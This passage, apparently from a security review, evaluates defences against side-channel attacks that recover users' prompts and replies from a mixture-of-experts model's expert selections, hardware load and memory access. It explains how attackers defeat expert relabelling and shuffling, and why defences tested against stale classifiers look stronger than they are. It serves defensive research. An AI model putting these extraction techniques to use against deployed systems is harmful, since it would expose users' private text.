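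Another proposal is to add noise to the router's scores, so that the same text sometimes activates different experts. Nuriyev and Kulp added random errors to the recorded selections, rather than to the routing itself, and found that their decoder became less accurate but still worked. Nobody has measured how much noise a deployed router would need or how much worse the model's answers would become. Mild noise would change only the choices between experts with similar scores, and the unchanged selections may be enough for an attacker. Ding and colleagues' classifier recovered most reply tokens even with several wrong selections in each footprint.

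The remaining proposals are also untested. Ding and colleagues suggest using less specialised experts and training the router with differential privacy, a formal method of adding noise to limit what an output can reveal about any one input. They expect both changes to make the model's answers worse. Nuriyev and Kulp suggest dummy computations and physical shielding. The only measured blurring of these channels came from other people using the machine, which an operator can't count on for protection.

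### Removing the attacker's access

The easiest defence is for operators not to log, return or export expert selections unless they protect them as carefully as the text itself, as Nuriyev and Kulp recommend. An attacker who can read the selections in a monitoring log doesn't need a side channel.

Against a program on the same machine, each restriction closes some of the four channels that Ding and colleagues built and leaves others open.

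| Restriction | Closes | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Only administrators can read GPU performance counters | Expert load on the GPU | The other three |
| Programs can't share the memory that holds the model | Expert sequence on both chips | Expert load on both chips |
| Each customer has whole processor cores | Both CPU channels | Both GPU channels |
| Each customer has a whole GPU | Both GPU channels | Both CPU channels |

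The table is inferred from the access each channel requires. Nobody has repeated the attacks with each restriction in place, and an attacker might find a substitute for a channel the operator closes. GPU partitions and encrypted virtual machines are weaker forms of isolation because both leak in the ways described earlier.

Ding and colleagues also propose restricting access to precise timers. For the expert load, the restriction would have to be severe, because even a clock rounded to the nearest microsecond would measure it well. DeepSeek-V2 Lite processed a prompt in 0.37 seconds, which works out to at most 0.22 milliseconds for each of its 1,664 experts. Ding and colleagues suggest watching for background programs that probe memory unusually often, but they report no detection rates.

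Spreading the experts across several devices would hide part of the load from an attacker on one device, but the traffic between devices would then need its own padding.

### Private weights and secret layouts

An operator can also try to make the public copy useless for profiling. Keeping the weights private prevents an attacker from computing footprints on their own hardware, but a small private change to a public model may not be enough. The attack by Jo and colleagues still worked when the victim had added a private adapter. They also point out that an attacker may be able to identify an undisclosed public model from its behaviour and download it.

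Keeping the arrangement of the weights in memory secret has a similar weakness, because the arrangement is the same for every request. Jo and colleagues suggest shuffling the neurons' weights within the model file and encrypting it, so that the host can't tell which memory page belongs to which neuron. Encryption alone would leave the order intact. But an attacker who can send prompts to the deployed model can observe which pages each prompt uses and build a profile without learning the arrangement. Lee and colleagues reach the same conclusion about tokenizer tables, where hiding the layout "gives no real protection".

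Changing the secret regularly helps only if the secret expires before the attacker can build a profile. The cache attack in *Detokenization Leaks* needed about six minutes of prompts after each restart to build one. If the operator restarted the program once a day, the attacker could use each profile for 99.6% of the day.

Nuriyev and Kulp propose periodically relabelling the experts. This would affect a channel that observes memory only if the server also moved the weights. An attacker can use known prompts to find the new order, without searching the roughly $10^{89}$ possible orders of a layer with 64 experts. Suppose a server relabels the four experts in the small example. The attacker sends the two known prompts and sees the loads (3, 8, 1, 8) and (4, 5, 4, 7), where a local copy gives (8, 8, 3, 1) and (7, 5, 4, 4). The first prompt shows that experts 3 and 4 are now in the first and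 third places. The second shows that expert 2 is in the second place and expert 1 in the fourth. The attacker now knows the new order and can keep using the old profile.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, broke a related defence by matching values in this way. In the systems they attacked, the user's computer carries out part of an encrypted model's calculation and sees intermediate values. The server shuffles these values differently each time to protect its weights. Li and colleagues produced nearly identical sets of values, so they could pair each value in one set with the nearest one in another. This avoided having to guess the order of hundreds of values, which earlier researchers had argued nobody could do. For about $1 in queries, they recovered the weights of two small models almost exactly, up to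 a reordering that didn't affect the calculation. Although they recovered weights rather than a user's prompt, their attack shows that a shuffle can be insecure even when the number of possible orders is very large.

### How an old profile overstates protection

A researcher who tests a defence with a classifier trained before the defence was added learns only whether that classifier is out of date. Suppose an expert processes an average of 10 tokens for prompts about asthma and 14 for prompts about diabetes, with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who guesses asthma below 12 tokens and diabetes above 12 is right 97.7% of the time.

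The defender now adds 8 dummy tokens to this expert's load for every prompt. The averages become 18 and 22, both far above the old classifier's threshold of 12. That classifier now predicts "diabetes" every time and is right for half of the prompts, so the defence appears perfect. An attacker who retrains on the defended system moves the threshold to 20 and is again right 97.7% of the time.

If the number of dummy tokens varies at random, with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 4, the total standard deviation rises to $\sqrt{1^2+4^2} = 4.12$. The retrained attacker's accuracy falls to 69%, so this defence does something. But an attacker who can combine 26 such experts, one from each layer, with independent dummy tokens, separates the illnesses by

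$$\Delta = \frac{4}{4.12}\sqrt{26} \approx 4.95$$

standard deviations.

| Defence | Old profile | Retrained attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Always 8 dummy tokens | 50% | 97.7% |
| Random number of dummy tokens, one expert | 53% | 69% |
| Random number of dummy tokens, 26 experts | 50% | 99.3% |

The same thing happens to real defences. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* tests a defence that slightly changes an image's pixels to alter the power signal produced by processing it. This stopped the original attack from classifying several of the selected test images. Attackers who retrained on altered images regained accuracy at the strongest setting with every classifier tested. The defence applies the same public rule to every image, so an attacker can produce as many altered training images as needed.

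*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) reports a similar pattern for membership inference attacks on training data. Removing revealing tokens reduced the attack's score to 0.548 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two attacks adapted to the defence scored 0.653 and 0.694.

### Testing the defended system

In a proper test, the attacker knows how the defence works and can run it. The assessor fixes the defence's settings, records new footprints and traces with it switched on, and trains the attack from scratch on these recordings. The test prompts should be new and come from a separate recording session. If the defence uses randomness, the random values should also be new, because a classifier could otherwise rely on values it learned in training.

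*Adaptive Traffic Camouflage* (2026) describes such a test for a defence that disguises the network traffic of household devices. It compares an attacker who trains only on undefended traffic with one who trains from scratch on both undefended and defended traffic. The difference between their results shows how much of the apparent protection comes from the first attacker's outdated profile. It then tests the second attacker on a fresh random run of the same defence, and adds a third who keeps updating an old classifier as defended traffic arrives. Other attackers use information the defence doesn't try to hide, such as network addresses. For a language model, an assessor would similarly test an attacker who combines the padded expert load with the prompt's length and any channel that remains open.

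A retrained attack may fail only because it is weak. Yang and Liu checked for this when they tested their encryption. They trained a decoder on the data that a server running one expert receives. Without encryption, the decoder recovered 99.8% of tokens in the first layer. With encryption, it was right between 0.19% and 1.20% of the time across the layers and experts tested, about as often as always guessing the most common token. When they deliberately broke the encryption by reusing a secret key, accuracy in the first layer rose to 98.8%, which showed that the same attack could find the information when it was there. An assessor can check a test of random padding in the same way, by fixing the number of dummy tokens and seeing whether the attack's accuracy rises.

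The assessor should report the attack's remaining accuracy next to the chance level, with a margin of error and the length of the inputs. In Yang and Liu's results, the remaining accuracy of 25.0% is less than half the original but still four times chance, and it rises to 43.8% when the inputs are four times as long.

The same report should state how much the defence slows the model and worsens its answers. To measure speed, the assessor should record the wait for the first token and the time for each later one, on the hardware that the operator will use. To measure quality, the assessor should run the defended model on ordinary tasks, as Zhou and colleagues did. A defence's effect on the victim's model needs measuring as well as its effect on the attacker's, because the pixel defence reduced the accuracy of the victim's own model more than the attacker's on the full set of test images.
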